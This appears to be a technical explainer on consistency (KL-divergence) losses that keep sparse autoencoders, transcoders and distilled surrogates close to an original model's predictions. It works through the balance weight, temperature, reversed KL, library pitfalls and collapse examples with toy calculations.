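# Keeping a modified model's predictions close to the original while training an interpretable component

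## The original model, the modified model and the loss that ties them together

A neural network such as a language model computes its predictions from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can explain the predictions just by reading those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, often add a layer or module to the network whose internal values people can label and inspect. Others train a separate, simpler model to give the same answers. Either way, they start with a trained network they want to explain, the original model, and end up with a different model that resembles it. To keep the two models' predictions close, they can add a consistency loss, a term in the training loss that grows as the new model's predictions diverge from the original's. Researchers disagree about how much weight this term deserves, and about whether close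 agreement in predictions justifies any conclusion about what happens inside the original.

### From activations to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds two further vectors to it: the output of an attention module, which carries information over from other positions in the text, and the output of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. For layer $\ell$,

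$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Vectors of this kind, along with the outputs of the individual modules, are the model's activations.

After the last layer the model converts the final activation into one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

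$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the original model predicts the next token after "The cat slept on the". If its logits are 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

Cross-entropy scores this prediction against the text. If the true next token is "mat", the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$, and the other two probabilities do not affect it. The task loss is the average cross-entropy over many tokens, or over labelled examples for a classifier.

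KL divergence compares two whole distributions instead. With $p$ for the original model and $q$ for the modified one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the modified model gives the three tokens 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Its task loss is still 0.36, the same as the original's, but the KL divergence is $0 + 0.20 \ln 4 + 0.10 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$ because the modified model has moved probability from "sofa" to "roof". If it instead gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the task loss drops to 0.11, so it predicts this token better than the original does, but the KL divergence is still 0.17. A consistency loss therefore penalises predictions that are better than the original's as well as those that are worse.

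The order of the two distributions matters. With the modified model first, the 0.19 above becomes 0.16. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)$ grows large when the modified model assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the original, whereas $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$ grows large when the original assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the modified model. The order varies between papers.

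The cross-entropy of $q$ against the full distribution $p$, $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)$ plus the entropy of $p$. The entropy term is constant because the original model stays fixed, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to the modified model's parameters. This is why some papers describe their consistency loss as a KL divergence and others as a cross-entropy with "soft targets".

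### Inserting a component, or training a surrogate

In the first set-up, the researcher takes the activation $a$ at some layer of the original model, feeds it into an interpretable component, and passes the component's output $\hat a$ to the remaining layers in place of $a$. The network with the component inserted is the modified model. Researchers usually freeze the original weights and train only the component, but some also adjust the surrounding weights to suit it. Karvonen (2025) points out in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that this adjustment changes the model under study.

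The component is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes a strength for every direction, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the active directions in proportion:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = D^\top z + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Researchers call the entries of $z$ features and try to name each one from the text that activates it. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. A lower L0 means a sparser description, which researchers hope is also more readable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, using dictionaries of 46,080 directions.

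A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Like an SAE, it uses only a few active features at a time. It can therefore replace the MLP's computation with an interpretable one, whereas an SAE describes an activation that the model has already computed.

People choose the features in a concept layer beforehand. A bird classifier, for example, might have to compute scores for "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" and then derive the species from those scores alone. A user can overwrite a score and see how the answer changes. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy tends to fall when the list of concepts omits something the task needs, and that designs that let extra information through recover the accuracy but are less readable.

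The other set-up leaves the original model unchanged. The researcher trains a surrogate, such as a decision tree, on the original's predictions for a set of inputs. The surrogate shares no parts with the original, so the two can resemble each other only in their predictions.

### Why insertion changes the predictions

If $\hat a$ equalled $a$, the modified model would make the same predictions as the original, but a few dozen dictionary directions cannot reproduce every activation in full. Karvonen calls SAE reconstructions inherently imperfect at any given level of sparsity. The remaining error passes through all the later layers and changes the logits.

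Researchers usually measure the damage by the increase in cross-entropy, which is how much worse the model predicts the true next token once the component is in place. GPT-2 small had a cross-entropy of 3.139 on Braun and colleagues' evaluation text. Inserting an SAE trained in the standard way halfway through the network, with about 69 features active per token, raised this by 0.145, which means the geometric mean probability of the true token fell by 13 to 14 per cent. As the toy example shows, cross-entropy can stay the same even when the model's predictions change, because better predictions on some tokens can offset worse predictions on others.

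Replacing more of the network makes the modified model's predictions diverge further from the original's. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) that replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer transformer at once with readable reconstructions. These came from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

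Differences between the two models' predictions are a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the original. If a researcher finds that a feature labelled "legal language" drives a prediction in the modified model, but the original predicts something else on the same text, the researcher has explained a prediction that the original never made. Even where the two models agree, the part of the activation that the component fails to capture (the reconstruction error) may matter. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a significant share of some causal effects passed through this error, outside every labelled feature.

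A modified model is mechanistically faithful if it produces the original's outputs by the same internal computation. A low KL divergence is not enough to establish this, because two networks can reach the same output by different computations.

### The general objective

Most of the training recipes in this area are special cases of one sum:

$$L = \underbrace{-\ln q(y)}_{\text{task loss}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{consistency loss}} \;+\; \gamma\, \underbrace{\|a - \hat a\|_2^2}_{\substack{\text{activation}\\ \text{reconstruction loss}}} \;+\; \phi\, \underbrace{\|z\|_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

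Here $y$ is the true label or next token, and the balance weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement with the original model matters relative to the other terms. The activation reconstruction loss compares activations inside the network, while the consistency loss compares only the final outputs. The sparsity penalty sums the sizes of the feature activations. It uses sizes because the more direct measure, the number of active features, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly.

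Many interpretability methods set one or more of these weights to zero.

| Method | Task loss | Consistency loss | Activation reconstruction loss | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | no | no | yes, where the SAE sits | yes |
| Transcoder | no | no | yes, on the MLP's output | yes |
| End-to-end SAE (Braun and colleagues) | no | yes | no, or only at later layers | yes |
| TopK SAE with a short final KL phase (Karvonen) | no | yes, in the final phase | yes | no |

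The last row has no sparsity penalty because a TopK SAE sets the sparsity directly, by keeping only the $K$ strongest features on each token and zeroing the rest. "End-to-end" means the training signal passes back from the final output distribution through the rest of the network. Braun and colleagues write their penalty with the modified model first, as $KL(\hat y, y)$, the reverse of the order in the formula above.

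None of the four methods trains on the true labels. That makes sense if the aim is to explain the original model, since an explanation should cover the model's mistakes, and a task loss would push the component to correct them. People add a task loss when they also want to use the result as a predictor, and much of the earlier work that the consistency loss is based on used one too.

### Surrogates, distillation and Learning without Forgetting

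Researchers were fitting readable models to networks' answers before deep learning. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented TREPAN in the mid-1990s, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network as a black box. Because the network can label any input, TREPAN can generate new examples where needed, and it examined at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy, the share of test cases that the tree gets right, and fidelity, the share on which the tree and the network give the same class. Fidelity ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent across four data sets. The trees were also more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the labels. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's tree reached 81.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.0 for C4.5 and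 84.5 for the network. So learning from the network's answers worked better than learning from the raw data, at least on these small problems.

For a while, the idea was used for compression rather than explanation. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) aimed to compress ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into one model small and fast enough for a hand-held device. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) had the same practical aim in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which gave the technique its current name, distillation. They argued that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. For example, a network may be very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. To raise these small probabilities, they divided all logits by a temperature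 $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 2$, the toy distribution of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 softens to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. They showed that at very high temperatures the method amounts to matching the logits themselves by squared error, as Caruana's group had done.

Their loss already has the first two terms of the general objective. It is a weighted average of the cross-entropy with the large model's soft targets and the cross-entropy with the true labels. They generally got the best results by giving the labels considerably less weight. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained without regularisation, made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another test, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one bias term,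 it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, because the soft targets on other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) applied the distillation loss to a network and its own earlier version, a setup closer to the modified model of interpretability research. They wanted to teach an image classifier a new task without access to the old training data. They first recorded the original network's outputs on the new task's images. They then added output units for the new task and trained the whole network on the sum of two terms, the cross-entropy on the new labels and a distillation loss that keeps the old outputs near their recorded values. The distillation loss is multiplied by a "loss balance weight", which they set to 1 in most experiments; raising it favours the old task. They also tried other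 reasonable measures of similarity between old and new outputs and found little difference, which suggests that in their setting constraining the outputs mattered more than the choice of measure.

The parallel is imperfect because in Li and Hoiem's network the labels and the recorded outputs apply to different output units, and the two loss terms compete only through the layers that the tasks share. When a researcher inserts a component into a language model and trains on both terms, the same next-token distribution has to fit both the labels and the original model's predictions.

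*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) again used distillation for explanation. A trained network helped create a tree whose chain of decisions a person can follow. As with TREPAN, the tree generalised better than one learned directly from the training data.

### Consistency training is something else

"Consistency" has a second meaning in machine learning. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use "consistency training" for procedures that push one model to give similar outputs across related inputs or sampling procedures. They write the objective as

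$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big],$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting or sampling the same question, $f_\theta$ is some function of the model's outputs or internal states, and $d$ measures the distance between the results. In one of the seven methods they tested, the model answers a plain question and then trains to give that same answer when the user has slipped in a wrong suggestion. Another does the same with activations in place of answers, and so looks on paper much like an activation reconstruction loss.

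The consistency loss compares the modified model with the original, which never changes, on the same input, whereas consistency training compares one model's behaviour across two versions of an input. A modified model can therefore have a consistency loss of zero and still give contradictory answers when a question is rephrased, provided that the original does too.

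## What the balance weight does

When a modified model trains on both the true labels and the original model's predictions, the two losses add up to a single cross-entropy against a weighted average of the two targets. The balance weight sets the proportions of that average. A model that could output any distribution would end training at exactly this average. Most of the practical complications arise because a sparse component can produce only some distributions.

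### One averaged target

Write $d$ for the label distribution: for a given input, how often each token actually comes next. Over many occurrences of that input, the task loss $-\ln q(y)$ averages to $-\sum_i d_i \ln q_i$. Now add $\lambda$ times the KL divergence and collect the terms that contain $q$:

$$-\sum_i d_i \ln q_i + \lambda \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;=\; -\sum_i (d_i + \lambda p_i)\ln q_i \;+\; \lambda\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

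The last term depends only on the original model, which stays fixed, so it has no effect on training. The weights $d_i + \lambda p_i$ sum to $1+\lambda$. Dividing by that total turns them into a probability distribution $m$, and the whole loss becomes

$$(1+\lambda)\Big(-\sum_i m_i \ln q_i\Big) + \text{constant}, \qquad m = \frac{d + \lambda p}{1+\lambda}.$$

A cross-entropy against a fixed distribution is lowest when the prediction equals that distribution, so an unrestricted model ends at $q = m$. The gradient tells the same story. For a softmax output, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target, which here gives

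$$(1+\lambda)(q - m) = (q - d) + \lambda (q - p).$$

Since $m - p = (d-p)/(1+\lambda)$, the modified model's prediction lies a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from the original's prediction to the labels. That is halfway at $\lambda = 1$ and a fifth of the way at $\lambda = 4$. At any finite $\lambda$, the two models' predictions differ unless the original already matches the labels.

This example reuses "The cat slept on the", but with an original model that predicts less well than the earlier one. In the text, "mat", "sofa" and "roof" follow with frequencies $d = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, but the original model gives them probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. The losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

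| Balance weight $\lambda$ | Where $q$ ends | Task loss | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.829 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.10 | 0.866 | 0.004 |
| no limit | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.899 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the modified model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.3, while the original gives it 0.4, so the component is flawed as an explanation of the original. The task loss doesn't reveal this flaw. It falls from the original's 0.899 to 0.829, which on its own would suggest that the component had done no harm or had even improved the model. The KL divergence does reflect the change, but its value of 0.024 is easy to overlook. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift in probability, so a KL that looks negligible can accompany a substantial shift.

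Real text seldom repeats a long context, so $d$ usually puts all its probability on the one token that followed. If that token is "mat", the target at $\lambda = 1$ is (0.75, 0.20, 0.05); if it is "sofa", the target is (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). A model flexible enough to memorise its training text could fit each of these targets separately, but one that has to treat similar contexts alike ends up near their average, which is again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

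Speech recognition engineers used this loss before interpretability researchers did. They wanted to adapt acoustic models trained on many speakers to a new speaker or setting, using a small amount of speech and without overfitting. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, added a KL term to keep the adapted network's output distribution close to the unadapted network's. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) gives the loss with weights $1-\rho$ on the labels and $\rho$ on the original's predictions, and notes that the KL term amounts to changing the target distribution. Here $\rho = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 4$ corresponds to $\rho = 0.8$. *DNN adaptation by automatic quality estimation of ASR hypotheses* (2017) notes that the original network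 need not have been trained by minimising cross-entropy, since the derivation does not depend on where $p$ came from.

### Why the cross-entropy increase can mislead

The cross-entropy increase and the KL divergence average the same log ratios with different weights:

$$\text{cross-entropy increase} = \sum_i d_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

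The cross-entropy increase equals the KL divergence if the original model's predictions match the label frequencies exactly ($p = d$). Otherwise they differ by $\sum_i (d_i - p_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, the cross-entropy increase is $-0.070$, but the KL divergence is $+0.024$.

Over a large body of text, the difference still averages out if the original model's mistakes, $d - p$, have no systematic relation to the changes that the component introduces. That seems a fair first guess for a component that never trained on labels and merely loses some information. It is a poor guess when training includes a task loss, because gradient descent then favors changes that correct the original's mistakes. The cross-entropy increase is therefore least reliable as a measure of agreement in those runs, and researchers who train that way should report the KL divergence too.

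### When sparsity keeps the model from the target

A component with a few dozen active features can produce only some distributions $q$ on a given input. Since the cross-entropy against $m$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\|q)$ plus a constant, training on the two output losses finds the one of these with the lowest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\|q)$, averaged over the training inputs.

Suppose the component has no feature that separates "sofa" from "roof", so the modified model always gives them equal probability. It does best by giving each the average of their two target values. With no consistency loss it ends at (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and its KL from the original is 0.184. At $\lambda = 1$ it ends at (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and the KL is 0.117. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity it approaches (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), and the KL approaches 0.096. Beyond $\lambda = 1$, most of the disagreement comes from the missing feature,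 and no choice of weight can remove that part. The last case also shows that the increase in cross-entropy can badly understate the disagreement. The increase is only 0.002, because the loss on "sofa" almost exactly cancels the gains on "roof".

How much the two losses conflict also depends on how good the component is. For a given token, the gradients of the two losses have opposite signs only when $q_i$ lies between $d_i$ and $p_i$. Suppose a crude component gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The label term and the consistency term both raise "mat" and lower "roof". They disagree only about "sofa", where they cancel at $\lambda = 1$. Early in training, or with a very sparse component, the balance weight may therefore matter little.

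When the loss includes a sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ also changes that penalty's relative weight. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 moves the target towards the original model's predictions, but it also raises the factor $1+\lambda$ from 2 to 5, which multiplies the output part of the loss by 2.5. This has the same effect as cutting the sparsity weight $\phi$ to 40 per cent of its value, so more features will usually become active. A researcher who then finds closer agreement with the original can't tell whether the new target or the extra features produced it. The speech engineers' version avoids this problem because its weights, $1-\rho$ and $\rho$, always sum to one. Another remedy is to adjust $\phi$ until L0 returns to its old value.

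### The reversed KL

With the modified model first, the consistency loss is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \ln (q_i/p_i)$. *Regularizing cross entropy loss via minimum entropy and K-L divergence* (2025) calls the reversed form "quite different", because the network's own output now supplies the weights in the average. The terms no longer combine into one cross-entropy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the condition

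$$\lambda \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \frac{d_i}{q_i} = c \quad\text{for every token } i,$$

where the constant $c$ has to make the probabilities sum to one. This has no closed-form solution, so one solves it numerically. For the running example at $\lambda = 1$ the answer is about (0.603, 0.296, 0.101), hardly different from the mixture.

The direction starts to matter when the original model gives a token almost no probability. For example, the original's prediction could change to (0.599, 0.400, 0.001) while the labels stay the same, with "roof" still following 10 per cent of the time. With the original first, the modified model gives "roof" a probability of 0.0505, the plain average of 0.001 and 0.10. With the modified model first, it gives "roof" only about 0.024, because the reversed loss heavily penalizes probability where $p$ has little.

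The reversed loss does little to correct the opposite error, in which the modified model nearly drops a token that is likely under the original. Its gradient on a logit is $q_i\,[\ln(q_i/p_i) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)]$, and the factor $q_i$ makes it small for such a token. If the original gives probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the modified model gives (0.899, 0.001, 0.100), the gradient on the logit for the second token, "sofa", is $-0.399$ with the original first in the divergence. With the modified model first, it is about $-0.0065$, some sixty times weaker. A component that has lost an alternative will therefore recover it more slowly under the reversed loss.

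Without a task loss, both versions of the divergence are zero only at $q = p$, so the choice between them affects the result only because the component is restricted. The component that can't separate "sofa" from "roof" ends at (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) when the original model comes first and at about (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) when the modified model comes first.

A paper's formula may not show which version of the KL divergence its code minimises, so the only safe way to find out is to read the released code. Karvonen writes $KL(f(\hat x), f(x))$, with the modified model first, as Braun and colleagues do. But PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the standard KL function in the most common library for training networks, takes the model's output first and the target second, and computes KL(target‖model). This differs from the usual mathematical notation, as its documentation notes. A researcher who copies the argument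 order from the function call into a formula will therefore write the reverse of what the code computes. The class in PyTorch's distillation code also takes the student's logits before the teacher's, but its name, *ForwardKLLoss*, makes the direction clearer.

The same function can also rescale the balance weight unnoticed. By default it averages over every entry in the tensor, including the vocabulary dimension, and the documentation warns that the result isn't the true KL divergence. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, this makes the loss 50,257 times smaller than the mean KL per token and reduces the effective $\lambda$ by the same factor. The recommended setting, "batchmean", divides the sum by the size of the first dimension only. If the tensor has separate dimensions for sequences and positions, that gives the KL per sequence, which for sequences of 1,024 tokens is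 1,024 times the mean KL per token. Two papers that both report $\lambda = 1$ may therefore have used very different effective weights.

### Temperature

Hinton and colleagues worked out what the distillation temperature $T$ does to the size of the gradient. With softened predictions $q^{(T)}$ and $p^{(T)}$, the gradient on each logit is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\right),$$

and when $T$ is large the difference in brackets itself shrinks as $1/T$. The gradient therefore falls roughly as $1/T^2$. At $T = 20$, the temperature they used on handwritten digits, an uncorrected consistency loss has something like 1/400 of its former influence relative to the labels. They advise multiplying the soft-target loss by $T^2$, so that changing the temperature doesn't also change the balance.

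The mixture result also fails when the temperature isn't 1, because the labels apply to the ordinary probabilities and the consistency loss to the softened ones, so no single distribution is the target for both. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, $T = 2$ and the $T^2$ correction, the optimum moves by less than half a percentage point on any token, so the mixture is still a decent approximation when the two targets are fairly close. Hinton and colleagues report that a weighted average of two losses worked better than using the labels to modify the soft targets. If modifying the soft targets meant averaging them with the labels, the two methods are identical at $T = 1$ by the mixture result, and any advantage must have come from the temperature.

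How soft the targets should be depends on how much the smaller model can represent. At low temperatures, tokens whose logits are far below average have little effect on the loss. These logits may be mostly noise, because the original's training hardly constrained them, or they may hold useful information. In the digit experiments, networks with 300 or more units in each hidden layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but networks with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. A very sparse component is more like the 30-unit networks. The losses used by Braun and colleagues and by Karvonen don't include a temperature, which amounts to $T = 1$ and gives most of the influence to tokens with high probability under the original model.

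### Choosing the weight

The simplest way to set the weight is to try several fixed values and keep the best. The objective then stays the same throughout training, and when the only terms are the two output losses, the researcher can use the mixture formula to interpret the chosen value. But the values don't carry over between combinations of terms, so each new combination needs its own search. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs from the same layer of GPT-2 small that increased cross-entropy by 0.125 to 0.145. The sparsity coefficient was 4.0 for the SAE trained on activation reconstruction, 3.0 for the one trained on KL divergence, and 50.0 for the one trained on KL divergence plus reconstruction at later layers.

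Karvonen met the same problem when he combined the consistency loss with an activation reconstruction loss, measured as mean squared error (MSE). This trade-off differs from the one between labels and predictions, since a perfect reconstruction would bring both losses to zero. They conflict only because a sparse component cannot reconstruct the activations perfectly. The scales of the two losses are unrelated. Karvonen saw ratios of MSE to KL from 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalised the activations, so a weight that suits one layer could be wrong by a factor of twenty at another.

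His solution is to recompute the weight on every batch:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

If a batch has an MSE of 2.0 and a KL of 0.01, then $\alpha = 200$, the weighted KL term is also 2.0, and the total is 2.0. The total always equals the MSE, whatever the KL is. Karvonen chose this design so that a sparsity penalty tuned for plain MSE training would keep its relative size when he switched losses. As a result, a plot of the training loss won't show whether agreement with the original model is improving, so one has to plot the KL separately.

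The effect on training depends on a detail of the code. If the program treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, then, leaving out the tiny $10^{-8}$,

$$\nabla L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla \mathrm{MSE} + \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}\nabla \mathrm{KL}\right) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2}\,\nabla\big(\ln \mathrm{MSE} + \ln \mathrm{KL}\big).$$

Each step therefore follows the gradient of the sum of the logarithms, so equal percentage reductions in the two losses count equally. For example, cutting the KL from 0.010 to 0.009 counts as much as cutting the MSE from 2.0 to 1.8. If the program instead differentiates through $\alpha$, the KL in its denominator cancels the KL in the loss, and the consistency loss has no effect on training. Karvonen's fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase by more than MSE training alone, so his code presumably treats $\alpha$ as a constant.

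The rule increases $\alpha$, the weight on the KL, as agreement improves. If the MSE stays at 2.0 and the KL falls to 0.001, $\alpha$ rises to 2,000. The KL term therefore keeps its influence even when it is nearly satisfied, whereas under a fixed weight it would gradually lose influence. In effect, the rule lowers the product of the two losses, which can become very small when only one of them does, so it is less neutral than "equal balance" suggests. This probably doesn't cause trouble in practice, because a sparse component can't bring its KL near zero.

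It also did not carry the sparsity penalty over perfectly. Karvonen found that L0 drifted in SAEs with an explicit penalty, so he added a small controller. At each step, the controller lowers the penalty by 0.1 per cent if L0 is below its target and raises it by 0.1 per cent otherwise. This let him set the level of sparsity directly instead of choosing a weight for it.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, do the same for the loss. They retrain a language model to use fewer attention edges, the links through which one position in the text reads from another, and they set a cap $\tau$ on the task loss in place of a weight:

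$$\min_\theta\ \text{expected number of edges} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{task loss} \le \tau .$$

To solve this by gradient descent they introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, a weight that the training itself adjusts:

$$\max_{\mu > 0}\ \min_\theta\ \big[\text{expected number of edges} + \mu\,(\text{task loss} - \tau)\big].$$

Training alternates between changing the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the bracket and changing $\mu$ to raise it. In the simplest version, $\mu$ changes by a small step size times the amount by which the task loss exceeds the cap $\tau$. While the loss is above the cap, $\mu$ increases and training puts more weight on prediction. Once the loss falls below the cap, $\mu$ decreases and training removes more edges. When the larger model's loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure for sparsity eased automatically until the model recovered. At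 a solution, $\mu$ is the number of further edges the model could lose per nat of extra task loss.

A cap is easier to reason about than a weight because it is measured in units of loss. Draye and colleagues capped task loss at 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for the open model OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their caps. A reader can tell that a 0.04-nat increase lowers the true token's geometric mean probability by about 4 per cent, but can learn little about a particular sparse model from $\lambda = 4$. Someone still has to choose the cap, $\tau$, because a tight one slows training and a loose one can reduce performance.

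Draye and colleagues cap the task loss, which is a weakness if the goal is to explain the original model. This cap permits any change in predictions that doesn't hurt accuracy on average, as with the component that had a cross-entropy increase of 0.002 and a KL of 0.096. They add a KL distillation loss alongside the constraint, and report that it makes training more stable and keeps the model's behaviour unchanged. Capping the KL divergence itself would be more direct. Training would then find the balance weight automatically, as the constraint's multiplier, and the researcher would only have to decide how much disagreement with the original is tolerable.

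### Collapse, and why a frozen target prevents it

A large balance weight could make a model agree in a useless way. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) saw this happen with a related loss in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They wanted MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same answer to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?". They fine-tuned it using only the symmetric KL between its predictions for the two phrasings (the average of the KL in both directions). Within the first epoch, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

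The loss allowed this because it compared two outputs of the model being trained. Any constant answer makes the two outputs identical, so the loss is zero. Adding cross-entropy on the true answers solved the problem. With equal weights on the two terms, the share of questions whose answer flipped under rephrasing fell from 14.6 to 4.4 per cent on 158 test questions. Accuracy went from 84.2 to 82.3 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. In their formula, $\lambda$ multiplies the cross-entropy term, the opposite of the balance weight here. Raising $\lambda$ reduced the gain in consistency, and lowering it risked a partial collapse.

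A consistency loss against a frozen original is zero only if $q = p$ on every training input, so a constant answer can't reach zero loss when the original's answers vary. Suppose the original gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. A modified model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 has a paraphrase loss of zero, but its average KL from the original is about 1.98 nats. Even the best constant answer, a probability of 0.5 on every question, has an average KL of 0.37 nats. Ruling out constant answers this way requires no labels, so methods that train a component only on the original's outputs can leave out the task loss.

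The protection depends on keeping the original model fixed. If training also updated the original model, the two models could reduce the KL divergence by both moving towards the same constant answer, and the paraphrase problem would return.

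## The view that a surrogate should fit the labels and the original model

A readable model is useful if it is accurate, but it explains another model only if the two agree. An accurate decision tree may differ from the original on the inputs the original gets wrong, and a tree that copies a poor original is little use for making decisions. It therefore seems natural to put both aims into the loss, with a task loss for accuracy and a consistency loss for agreement. Pursuing one aim often helps with the other, as when Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree became more accurate by learning from a network's answers. On this view, the weight that balances the two losses is just a setting to tune.

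Sometimes replacing the original would also reduce performance too much. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) compared fraud detectors for an online retailer, setting each one to flag 5 per cent of legitimate transactions. LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, caught 68.3 per cent of the fraud, a neural network caught 65.6 per cent, and a network that had to decide through human concepts caught 60.6 per cent. If the retailer switched from LightGBM to the concept-based network, it would miss about one in nine of the frauds it now catches. The researchers therefore left the detectors unchanged and trained a surrogate alongside them.

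### Concepts and the black box's score in one loss

The ConceptDistil surrogate first predicts six concepts that fraud analysts use, such as "suspicious delivery" and "good customer history". An attention mechanism then gives each concept a weight, and the surrogate's fraud score is the weighted sum of the concept predictions. The loss is

$$L = \rho\, L_{\text{score}} + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{concepts}}.$$

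The first term is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's score and the black box's score, and the second is the average cross-entropy against the concept labels. Neither term uses the true fraud labels. The human concept labels and the black box's predictions apply to different outputs, as in Li and Hoiem's network, so no output has two competing targets.

The two terms still conflict because of how the surrogate computes its score. The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so the score always lies between the lowest and highest concept predictions. Suppose a regular customer's purchase gets 0.9 for "good customer history" and 0.1 for each of the five suspicious concepts, while the black box gives it a fraud score of 0.02. The surrogate's score can't go below 0.1, and any attention to the good history raises it. The consistency loss therefore pushes the concept predictions down,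 even where they are right. Bento and colleagues call this sort of damage "task contamination". They tried blocking the gradient from the score to the concept predictions and, separately, training the concepts before the attention weights.

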